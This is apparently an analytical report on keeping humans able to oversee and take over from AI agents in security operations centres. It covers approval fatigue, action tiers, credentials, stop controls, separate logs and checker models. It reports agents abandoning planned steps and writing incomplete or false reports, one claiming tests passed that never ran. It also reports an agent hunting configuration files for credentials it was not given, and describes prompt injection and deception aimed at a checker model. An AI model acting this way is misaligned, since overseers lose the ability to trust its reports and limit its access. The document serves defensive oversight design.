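Even a skilled analyst needs time to build situation awareness when taking over from an agent. This means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In an intrusion, the analyst needs to know which machines and accounts the intruder controls, what the agent has blocked or changed, and which of its actions are unfinished. The analyst also needs to know which explanations the agent ruled out and which logs are missing.

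According to Bainbridge, operators build up their knowledge of a process as they work, and keep in mind their predictions and decisions rather than the raw readings. She reports that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. This was a habit in industrial plants, not a measurement of how long people need, and there appears to be no comparable figure for a SOC.

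The average criminal intruder moves on to other machines after 29 minutes, so a responder who needed 30 minutes to take over from the agent would be too late to prevent it. At Hugging Face, 30 minutes was only about 4% of the time the intruders took to get from one machine to several clusters. A slow takeover by the responder, like a wait for approval, does the most harm just before the intruder obtains a powerful credential.

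A responder who can't wait has to act on little information. For plants, Bainbridge recommends an automatic shutdown where that is simple and cheap. Otherwise, operators can practise a few responses so thoroughly that using them gives them time to think. A SOC could similarly have everyone on shift memorise a short list of containment steps, such as cutting a group of servers off from the internet. These steps would limit what the intruder could do while the responder caught up. The team would have to choose them beforehand with the servers' owners, because a responder in a hurry won't have time to find out who depends on those servers.

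An agent can write a handover note in seconds, but if the agent failed because it misread the evidence, the note will repeat the mistake. The note will also describe what the agent found, whereas the responder may most need to know where it didn't look. Bainbridge speculates that operators may learn little from a display that is very easy to take in, because people remember information better when they have had to work out its meaning. An analyst could likewise read a clear summary and feel well informed, but be unable to answer questions about it.

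The responder therefore needs records that don't come from the agent. The system that controls accounts can list those locked in the past day, and the monitoring console can show which machines are isolated. Both lists remain available if the agent stops halfway through an incident without leaving a note.

### When a supplier withdraws or changes the model

A team can lose its agent even when the agent is working well. On 12 June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their launch. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it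 suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Few SOCs could have come to depend on a model that was three days old, so the suspension probably did defenders little harm. An equally sudden order against a well-established model would be far more serious. The SOC in the earlier example receives 2,000 alerts a day, and its ten analysts can examine only 480 of them without an agent. After 18 days, it would have more than 27,000 unexamined alerts.

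Fable 5 also came back with a new filter that blocks more cybersecurity tasks, passes the blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user, according to Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back*. Anthropic warned that the filter might also catch legitimate coding and debugging. A SOC's agent built on Fable 5 could therefore get some of its answers from a model that the team had never tested in that role. The testing group BridgeMind said the model's debugging score had dropped from 86.2 to 25.9, but according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*, nobody has independently verified this. About two weeks after Fable 5 returned, hosted models refused to analyse Hugging Face's attack logs, though it is not publicly known whether the new filter was involved.

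Only a limited number of vetted US organisations regained access to Mythos 5, the stronger of the two at finding and exploiting flaws. A security operations centre in Britain or Japan would have had to work without it for longer.

*AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest commentary by Aybars Tuncdogan for the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that Britain should keep its access to AI models that find software flaws while reducing its dependence on them. He thinks the country needs access because human experts can't simply replace the models. But export controls or a supplier's policies, prices and safety rules could restrict that access. The most sensitive work would also require giving the supplier source code and plans of critical systems.

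Tuncdogan suggests a British-controlled platform that can run different models. It would send less sensitive work to the best commercial models and keep secret material on local ones, which could also take over if a supplier became unreliable. He wants organisations to use both kinds where possible and report where the local models fall behind.

This proposal for national policy is untested, and it concerns finding flaws more than watching a network. For a SOC, connecting a different model is easier than learning how it behaves with the team's tools and alerts. The team can't learn that on the day the first model becomes unavailable. Using both models in ordinary times, as Tuncdogan suggests, would give the team that knowledge in advance.

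### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Main cost | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-hosted fallback model | Hardware, upkeep and perhaps weaker results | Two organisations have used such models, without measuring them against hosted ones |
| Regular work without the agent | Slower triage | Only indirectly, in the studies of doctors |
| Written procedures | Writing them and keeping them up to date | No published test in a SOC found |
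| Manual drills | Staff time | No published test in a SOC found |

A small SOC can run its own model. The university's agent used open-weight models on a single NVIDIA computer inside the SOC, and analysts could choose between three of them. No supplier could switch these models off, and no sensitive data left the network. But the agent handled only 108 tickets in about three months, so the study doesn't show whether such a machine could cope with thousands of alerts a day. While the agent was offline for maintenance, its three heaviest users asked when it would be back.

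Even a weaker fallback model could help a great deal. Suppose the SOC's usual agent closes 80% of its 2,000 daily alerts and the fallback can safely close only 60%. With the fallback, the analysts would have 800 alerts to examine each day and time for 480, leaving 320 unexamined. With no agent, they would leave 1,520 unexamined.

Regular unassisted work keeps people in practice, and Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift. If each of the ten analysts spent an hour a day investigating alerts without seeing the agent's verdicts, they could get through about 60 a day between them. That would take ten of the 13 hours they have left after reviewing the alerts that the agent passes on. Rechecking alerts that the agent had closed would also test the agent. Most of those alerts would be harmless, so the team would need to mix in some from past attacks to give the analysts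 practice at recognising attacks.

Nobody knows how much unassisted work is enough to maintain skill. The Polish doctors did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If the rate fell because they lost skill, doing almost half their procedures unaided did not prevent that loss. A SOC could require new analysts to do some months of manual triage before they get the agent, but it would have to accept slower work from them during that time.

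Written procedures work best for facts that don't change during an attack, such as who owns a server, how to isolate it from the console and whom to call at night. They can't cover every situation, and Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the system to provide intelligence. People also need a way to carry the procedures out. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that designers may build AI-run industrial systems with no controls for people, which would make recovery harder. A SOC would have a similar problem if only the agent's account had permission to isolate machines. The team also needs a copy of the procedures it can read when the network is down.

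A drill can reveal such gaps before an attacker does. Four half-day drills a year would take ten analysts 160 hours, plus preparation time. The team could replay a past incident on a test system so that live alerts still get examined. The agent should be missing in some drills and running but wrong in others, which is harder to notice. If the drill starts halfway through the incident, the team can measure how long its analysts take to name the compromised accounts and list what the agent has done. The team would then have its own figure for takeover time and would not need to use one from plant operators.

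Bainbridge warns that no simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also thinks the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step in. Senior staff need training too, because calling the supervisor when the agent fails won't help a junior analyst if the supervisor is also out of practice.

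## Which arrangements keep a human able to intervene?

The simplest way to keep people in charge of an agent is to have someone approve every action before it happens. If an agent proposes 500 actions a day and each takes two minutes to check, the checking takes almost 17 hours, which is more than two analysts can do in eight-hour shifts. Checking only the riskiest 5%, or 25 actions, would take 50 minutes.

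The other 475 actions then go ahead without review. If 1% of them are harmful, about five harmful actions go ahead each day. The benefit of reviewing fewer actions therefore depends on how accurately they are sorted, and an agent that ranks its own proposals can place a dangerous one among those that skip review.

### How carefully do people approve?

The best figures on approval requests come from programmers who use Claude Code, which by default used to ask before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, while Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. At some point, 62% of users had switched off the requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a machine.

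Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* treats the 93% approval rate as a sign that the person in the loop is not working as a safety control. The rate alone cannot show that, because a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of an agent's commands if 97% of them were safe.

A test with planted commands gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did no harm, because only the text was different.) Anthropic also ran the same commands past an automatic checker, which uses a language model to decide whether an action may go ahead. Its published counts give this breakdown:

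| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Checker blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Checker allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the checker caught 89%. Of the 116 commands that got past the checker, the testers would have stopped only six. The testers' catch rate also fell as the session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Approval fatigue could explain that decline, but it could also be that the testers who saw the most requests were less careful to begin with.

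Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits when people let it run for longer. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with nothing to lose. An analyst who will have to deal with any resulting outage has more reason to read a request properly, so 13.6% is probably a poor estimate for a SOC. But an analyst who approves hundreds of requests a week could well become less careful in the same way.

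Users seem to look more carefully at larger decisions. They rejected 39% of the whole plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections were presumably about quality rather than danger. Still, a SOC could ask an analyst to approve one containment plan instead of 30 separate commands.

Approving an agent's plan gives a human control only if other software blocks actions outside the plan, because agents don't always keep to their plans. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) found that programming agents abandoned an average of 28% of the steps they had announced.

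Experienced users tend to move from approving steps (in the loop) to watching (on the loop). Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent work alone for longer but interrupted it more often. This could be a good use of attention if people interrupt at the right moments, but a count of interruptions does not show whether they do.

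### Sorting actions by reach and reversibility

A team that can't check every automated action can choose which ones to check mainly by two of Chismon's criteria, how far an action's effects reach and how easily they can be reversed.

| | The team can reverse it in minutes | Reversing it takes days or is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| **One ordinary machine or account** | The agent acts, and a person checks a sample later (isolating a laptop) | One person approves first (wiping a laptop) |
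| **Many people or systems** | One person approves first, unless an agreed rule covers the case (blocking a web domain for the whole company) | Two people approve first (deleting backups) |

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate's cybersecurity centre, 2026), six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain advise organisations to classify agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They recommend requiring human approval for actions where a mistake would do serious harm, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The agencies say the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval.

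Tiers can fail when small actions add up. Isolating one laptop belongs in the mildest tier, but an agent that isolates 300 laptops one at a time has stopped the office from working. A limit can prevent this, for example by making the agent ask a human for approval after five isolations in ten minutes. The same limit would slow the agent during a real outbreak spreading to dozens of machines, so somebody has to be available to lift it.

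The team also has to decide what an agent does when nobody answers its request. ASD's ACSC recommends that an agent in an uncertain situation stop and refer the matter to a person. Stopping is a safe default for most software, but during an intrusion it leaves the intruder free to continue. Whatever the team chooses, the record should show that nobody answered the request.

### When should an agent act before anyone reviews?

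The earlier calculation about isolating machines follows a general rule. Let *p* be the chance that the threat is real, *C* the cost of acting when it isn't, and *L* the loss the team avoids by not waiting. On average, acting first saves *p* × *L* and costs (1 − *p*) × *C*. It is worthwhile when the saving is larger, which means:

*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > *C* ÷ *L*

Equivalently, *p* must exceed *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*), which has the form of Chowdhury and Tanvir's escalation threshold. Suppose wrongly isolating a laptop costs £200 (*C*), and isolating it at once avoids a £5,000 loss (*L*) if the threat is real. The agent should act first if *p* is above about 4%. For a central server, with *C* at £500,000 and *L* at £1,000,000, *p* must be above about 33%.

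*L* is easy to overstate because it covers only the damage that waiting would allow. Suppose an attack would cost £1,000,000, but there is only a 5% chance that the intruder will do the damage in the 15 minutes before a person responds. *L* is then £50,000, and *p* would have to exceed 91% to justify disconnecting the server without review. If the intruder has just obtained a powerful password and the chance is 90%, *L* rises to £900,000 and the threshold falls to about 36%. A SOC with someone able to respond quickly therefore has less reason to let its agent act alone.

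The calculation also assumes that the reviewer makes the right decision. If the reviewer approves nearly everything, as Anthropic's testers did, the delay adds very little protection.

*C* and *L* are often guesses. If the laptop's *L* could be ten times higher or lower than £5,000, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.4% to 29%. For the server, the same uncertainty gives a range from about 5% to 83%. The team can still use the rule by checking whether the answer changes within the range. An alert that is 60% likely to be real justifies isolating the laptop at every threshold in its range, so the agent can act. For the server, the answer depends on the true value of *L*, so a person should decide.

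More careful arithmetic won't help if an attacker has distorted *p* with false or missing evidence. The team can exempt its most important systems from the rule, so that the agent can't disconnect them on its own, whatever the value of *p*. It can also require at least one piece of evidence from a source the attacker could not have written to.

### Permissions and temporary credentials

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task needs. Like a written scope, this limit works only if something outside the model enforces it, such as the operating system or the software that controls accounts.

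ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent that installs software updates and can write to any file. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, and cleaning up the logs destroys evidence. If its account could only install updates, the second request would fail however the model interpreted it.

Least privilege usually fails because somebody saved trouble by giving the agent too much access, or because nobody reviewed that access later. It can also fail when the agent finds credentials it wasn't given. Anthropic describes an internal incident in which an agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Restricting the agent's own account does little good if the agent can read a file containing the password to a more powerful account.

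Temporary credentials limit how long an agent, or someone who has stolen its identity, can use a powerful permission. The six agencies recommend issuing them for high-impact actions only when needed and letting them expire when the job is finished. Expiry does little against a thief who uses the credential at once, as the intruders at Hugging Face did.

Expiry doesn't undo actions taken with a credential either, so an isolated machine stays isolated. The service that issues credentials also becomes essential during an attack, so analysts need their own way to act if it fails.

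### Undoing an action and stopping the agent

A good way to undo mistakes lowers *C*, which makes it reasonable to delegate more. In the earlier retailer example, 75 minutes without card payments cost £50,000. If staff could see the agent's action and reverse it within 15 minutes, the cost would be £10,000. With *L* at £50,000, the threshold for acting first would fall from 50% to about 17%.

The team could also make containment temporary, so that an isolated machine reconnects after an hour unless a person confirms the isolation. This limits the harm from a mistaken isolation that nobody notices, but an intruder on a machine that nobody checks can wait out the hour. Some harm, such as sending confidential data to an outsider, cannot be undone.

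A stop control has to stop everything the agent has started. Some agents create other agents to do parts of a task, and these may carry on after the first one stops. Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause damage. If it has changed a password but not yet updated the software that uses it, the software will stop working. A useful stop control therefore shows which actions are unfinished. The person using it also needs the authority to do so at night.

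Stops can also be automatic. Claude Code stops and asks a person when its checker has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in one session. When running unattended, it exits instead. That is sensible for programming, but in a SOC an attacker might be able to switch off the defence by provoking three blocked actions in a row. A fixed script that takes over the most urgent containment steps would reduce this risk.

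### Records the agent cannot write

An analyst who comes back to an agent after an hour will probably start with the agent's own report. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared such reports with automatic logs of the agents' actions in a public collection of 5,851 programming sessions. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims.

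A report that listed all 59 actions would be no use to a busy person, so it should leave some out, but readers can't tell what is missing. When another language model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone, it scored 0.20 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. Reports on sessions that later needed human correction were only 1.6 percentage points less complete than the others, so an incomplete report gave almost no warning that something had gone wrong.

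The reports also became less faithful, and more like the agent's original plan, the further the agent departed from that plan. In a SOC, an agent might announce that it will search three logs, search only one, and then write a report that implies it searched all three. Some claims had no basis. One agent reported that all tests had passed, though its log showed that it had never run any.

These were programming agents, and more than four-fifths of the sessions used Claude Code. A language model did part of the matching between claims and actions, and when Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked it by hand, they found that it erred in the agents' favour. That error would make the reports look more complete than they were.

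The most basic problem is that the agent's own report may be the only record of its work, and a separate log fixes this. The six agencies recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it. The SOC's software could then show the agent's report next to a list of every action that changed a system. It could also mark claims such as "the account is locked" when the log has no record of a check.

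People still have to read and understand the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which ordinary logs proved cumbersome to check. A display designed to help people find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy. The log may also be incomplete, because some of an agent's tools run outside the systems the team monitors.

### Testing the reviewers and auditing the agent

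A SOC can measure its own approval fatigue as Anthropic did, by planting dangerous proposals in the queue and making sure they cannot run. Twenty such tests a month would be enough to reveal a reviewer who catches only 14% of them, but not to prove that a reviewer is very good, because someone who catches all 20 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%.

Frequent planted proposals keep reviewers alert, which is good for security but makes their measured performance look better than it otherwise would. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the plants. The more serious danger is that someone dismisses a real proposal as a test. To avoid this, reviewers should treat every proposal as real and learn only afterwards which ones were planted.

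Sampled audits cover the actions that nobody approved beforehand. If the agent takes 475 such actions a day and five are harmful, an auditor who checks 20 at random has about a 19% chance of finding at least one of the five that day. Over 20 working days, the chance rises to about 99%. By then the agent has taken about 100 harmful actions. Audits of this size can therefore help the team judge how good the agent is, but they are too slow to stop it.

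Random samples are also poor at finding a single disastrous action among thousands. The agencies recommend giving priority to cases where a guardrail intervened or a reviewer refused. This makes sense as an addition to the random sample but not as a replacement, because an action that nothing flagged would then never be reviewed. The auditor should also start from the separate log, because an auditor who starts from the agent's report will miss most of what the agent did.

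### A second agent as the checker

The checker that did so well against Anthropic's testers is the best-documented example of one AI model supervising another. It was introduced in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). A quick filter first looks at each action that could do real damage and blocks anything doubtful. A slower stage then reconsiders the blocked actions and releases the harmless ones.

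The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to get a command approved, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the checker.

Anthropic tested an early version of the checker on 10,000 ordinary actions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. In a second test, on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, the checker missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed code changes, and the checker treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. It could make the same mistake if an analyst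 told an agent to "deal with" a compromised server.

Later test results were better, but less reassuring than they look. Anthropic commissioned 720 prompt injection attempts, and none succeeded against three of its newer models with the checker switched on. Without the checker, only 0.09% succeeded on average, so it had almost nothing to stop. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model. Nasr and colleagues' work on published defences suggests that attacks written for this checker would succeed more often.

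Using this design for containment raises a further difficulty. Claude Code's checker mainly tests whether the user authorised an action, but a SOC's checker would also have to determine whether the server is really compromised. It can't do that without reading the logs, which may contain text the attacker wrote, so the attacker can try to deceive the checker as well as the agent.

Anthropic advises against using its checker in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, which would include most of the servers a SOC might disconnect. Yet in August it began making the checker the default for new sessions on several paid plans. A security team that wants people to approve each command should therefore have an administrator lock in that requirement, because the old default may no longer apply.

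### Widening autonomy after a record of success

Many teams will want to start an agent on small tasks and give it more freedom if it performs well. The six agencies recommend this, as well as reducing that freedom after failures.

The track record has to come from the kind of action the team wants to hand over. Ten thousand correctly sorted phishing emails are little evidence that an agent can safely disconnect a database. For rare actions, the team may be unable to build a sufficient record. An agent would need to complete about 3,000 isolations without a mistake before the team could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 1 in 1,000. A team that isolates ten central servers a year would need 300 years to observe that many. It can supplement the record with simulations and past incidents, but then it is relying on them to resemble the next attack.

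An agent's track record can also go out of date as soon as the supplier changes the model or the organisation rebuilds part of its network. An attacker may deliberately leave a new agent alone while the team is watching it closely. Widening an agent's autonomy works best for frequent, reversible actions, because the team can gather evidence quickly and recover from mistakes.

### Two schemes designed for SOCs

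Researchers have tried to combine these arrangements into complete schemes. Mohsin and colleagues define five levels of autonomy, numbered 0 to 4. *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, by Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues, defines four kinds of agent and adds a new task for the people who supervise them.

| What the agent does | Mohsin and colleagues | Yaich and colleagues |
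|---|---|---|
| Advises only | Level 1 | Assistant |
| Carries out set routines | Level 2, with approval for critical actions | Auto-Pilot, within scripted limits |
| Handles harder work | Level 3, with people supervising | Companion, reasoning alongside the analyst |
| Decides and acts | Level 4, with people auditing | Operator, with limited delegated powers |
| What was tested | One assistant in a simulated network | Nothing yet |

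Mohsin and colleagues also give a formula for how much autonomy an agent should have:

*A* = 1 − (λ₁*C* + λ₂*R*)(1 − *T*)

Here *C* is the complexity of the task, *R* its risk and *T* the team's trust in the agent, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The two λs are weights. The formula gives the agent less autonomy on complex, risky work, but high trust can cancel out this reduction. With both weights at 0.5, a task of the highest complexity and risk gets an autonomy score of 0.9 if trust is 0.9, which puts it at Level 4. If trust is 1, every task gets full autonomy. A team could use the formula to start a discussion, but it should set a fixed ceiling on autonomy for actions that it can't reverse.

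Mohsin and colleagues tried the scheme in exercises on a simulated port network, where four attackers faced ten defenders. The defenders had an assistant called CyberAlly, built on an OpenAI model, which worked mainly at Level 2. The researchers report that false positives fell from 70% to 35% and average response time fell from eight hours to 90 minutes. Their case study doesn't describe a comparison team that faced the same attacks without CyberAlly, so practice or easier scenarios could explain part of the improvement.

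The exercises also provide little evidence about oversight. Analysts checked everything at first and intervened less as their trust grew. Mohsin and colleagues present this trust as earned and describe CyberAlly's mistakes as rare. But they planted no errors to test whether analysts would still notice them, and analysts would also have intervened less if they had simply stopped checking. Analysts did reverse some of CyberAlly's unintended blocks, so they could still intervene at least some of the time.

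Yaich and colleagues divide the work of a security operations centre into 29 functions and classify each by how much thought, attention and coordination it needs. Choosing the right containment action takes slow, shared deliberation, but carrying it out needs little thought. This supports having people choose the action and software carry it out, though it doesn't solve the problem of an intruder who moves faster than people can deliberate.

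Yaich and colleagues' most practical idea is a thirtieth function, agent collaboration and oversight, which covers reviewing an agent's proposals, challenging its conclusions, adjusting its settings and stepping in. Making this a separate job forces a manager to give somebody time for it, whereas a scheme that only calls for a "human on the loop" can leave it to whoever is free. They don't estimate the hours it would take, and they leave prototypes and trials in real SOCs to future work.

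One reason to insist on those trials is Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 studies, cited by Yaich and colleagues. On average, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two did alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, which make up most of a security operations centre's work.

### What official texts require, and who answers

CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance on 1 May. The agencies offer it as advice, but not as legal advice. Many of its recommendations match the arrangements described above, but it reports no tests of how well they work together.

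ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. This is the broadest recommendation in their guidance and the hardest for a SOC to follow. An agent that investigates intrusions reads logs full of personal data and sometimes passwords, and an agent that contains intrusions acts on systems the organisation depends on. Taken literally, the advice rules out both uses, though it would still allow an agent to summarise public threat reports or draft a routine ticket. A SOC may have good reasons to use agents for more than this, but it would not be following the guidance.

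Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of AI systems classed as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. The date from which these rules apply depends on the type of system.

Many security agents will fall outside the Act's high-risk class. The class includes AI that serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure, such as the water or electricity supply, but a recital (an explanatory passage before the Act's articles) excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. An agent that also controlled water pumps, or that an employer also used to evaluate staff, could still be high-risk. Recitals guide how courts interpret a law but don't bind them as articles do, so an organisation with a borderline case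 needs legal advice.

No agent can pay damages or lose its job. If one disconnects a customer's server by mistake, their contracts and national law will determine whether the SOC's employer or the agent's supplier pays. The six agencies recommend that organisations write down in advance who owns the risk and who is responsible for errors. They warn that responsibility is harder to assign when several agents share a task, because it may not be clear from the logs which agent's decision caused the mistake.

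It is often unfair to hold the analyst who clicked "approve" responsible for what an agent did. If a manager gives one analyst 250 proposals to approve in a shift, the analyst has less than two minutes for each and no time for anything else. Responsibility should fall on the manager who set that workload and on whoever decided what the agent could do without approval.
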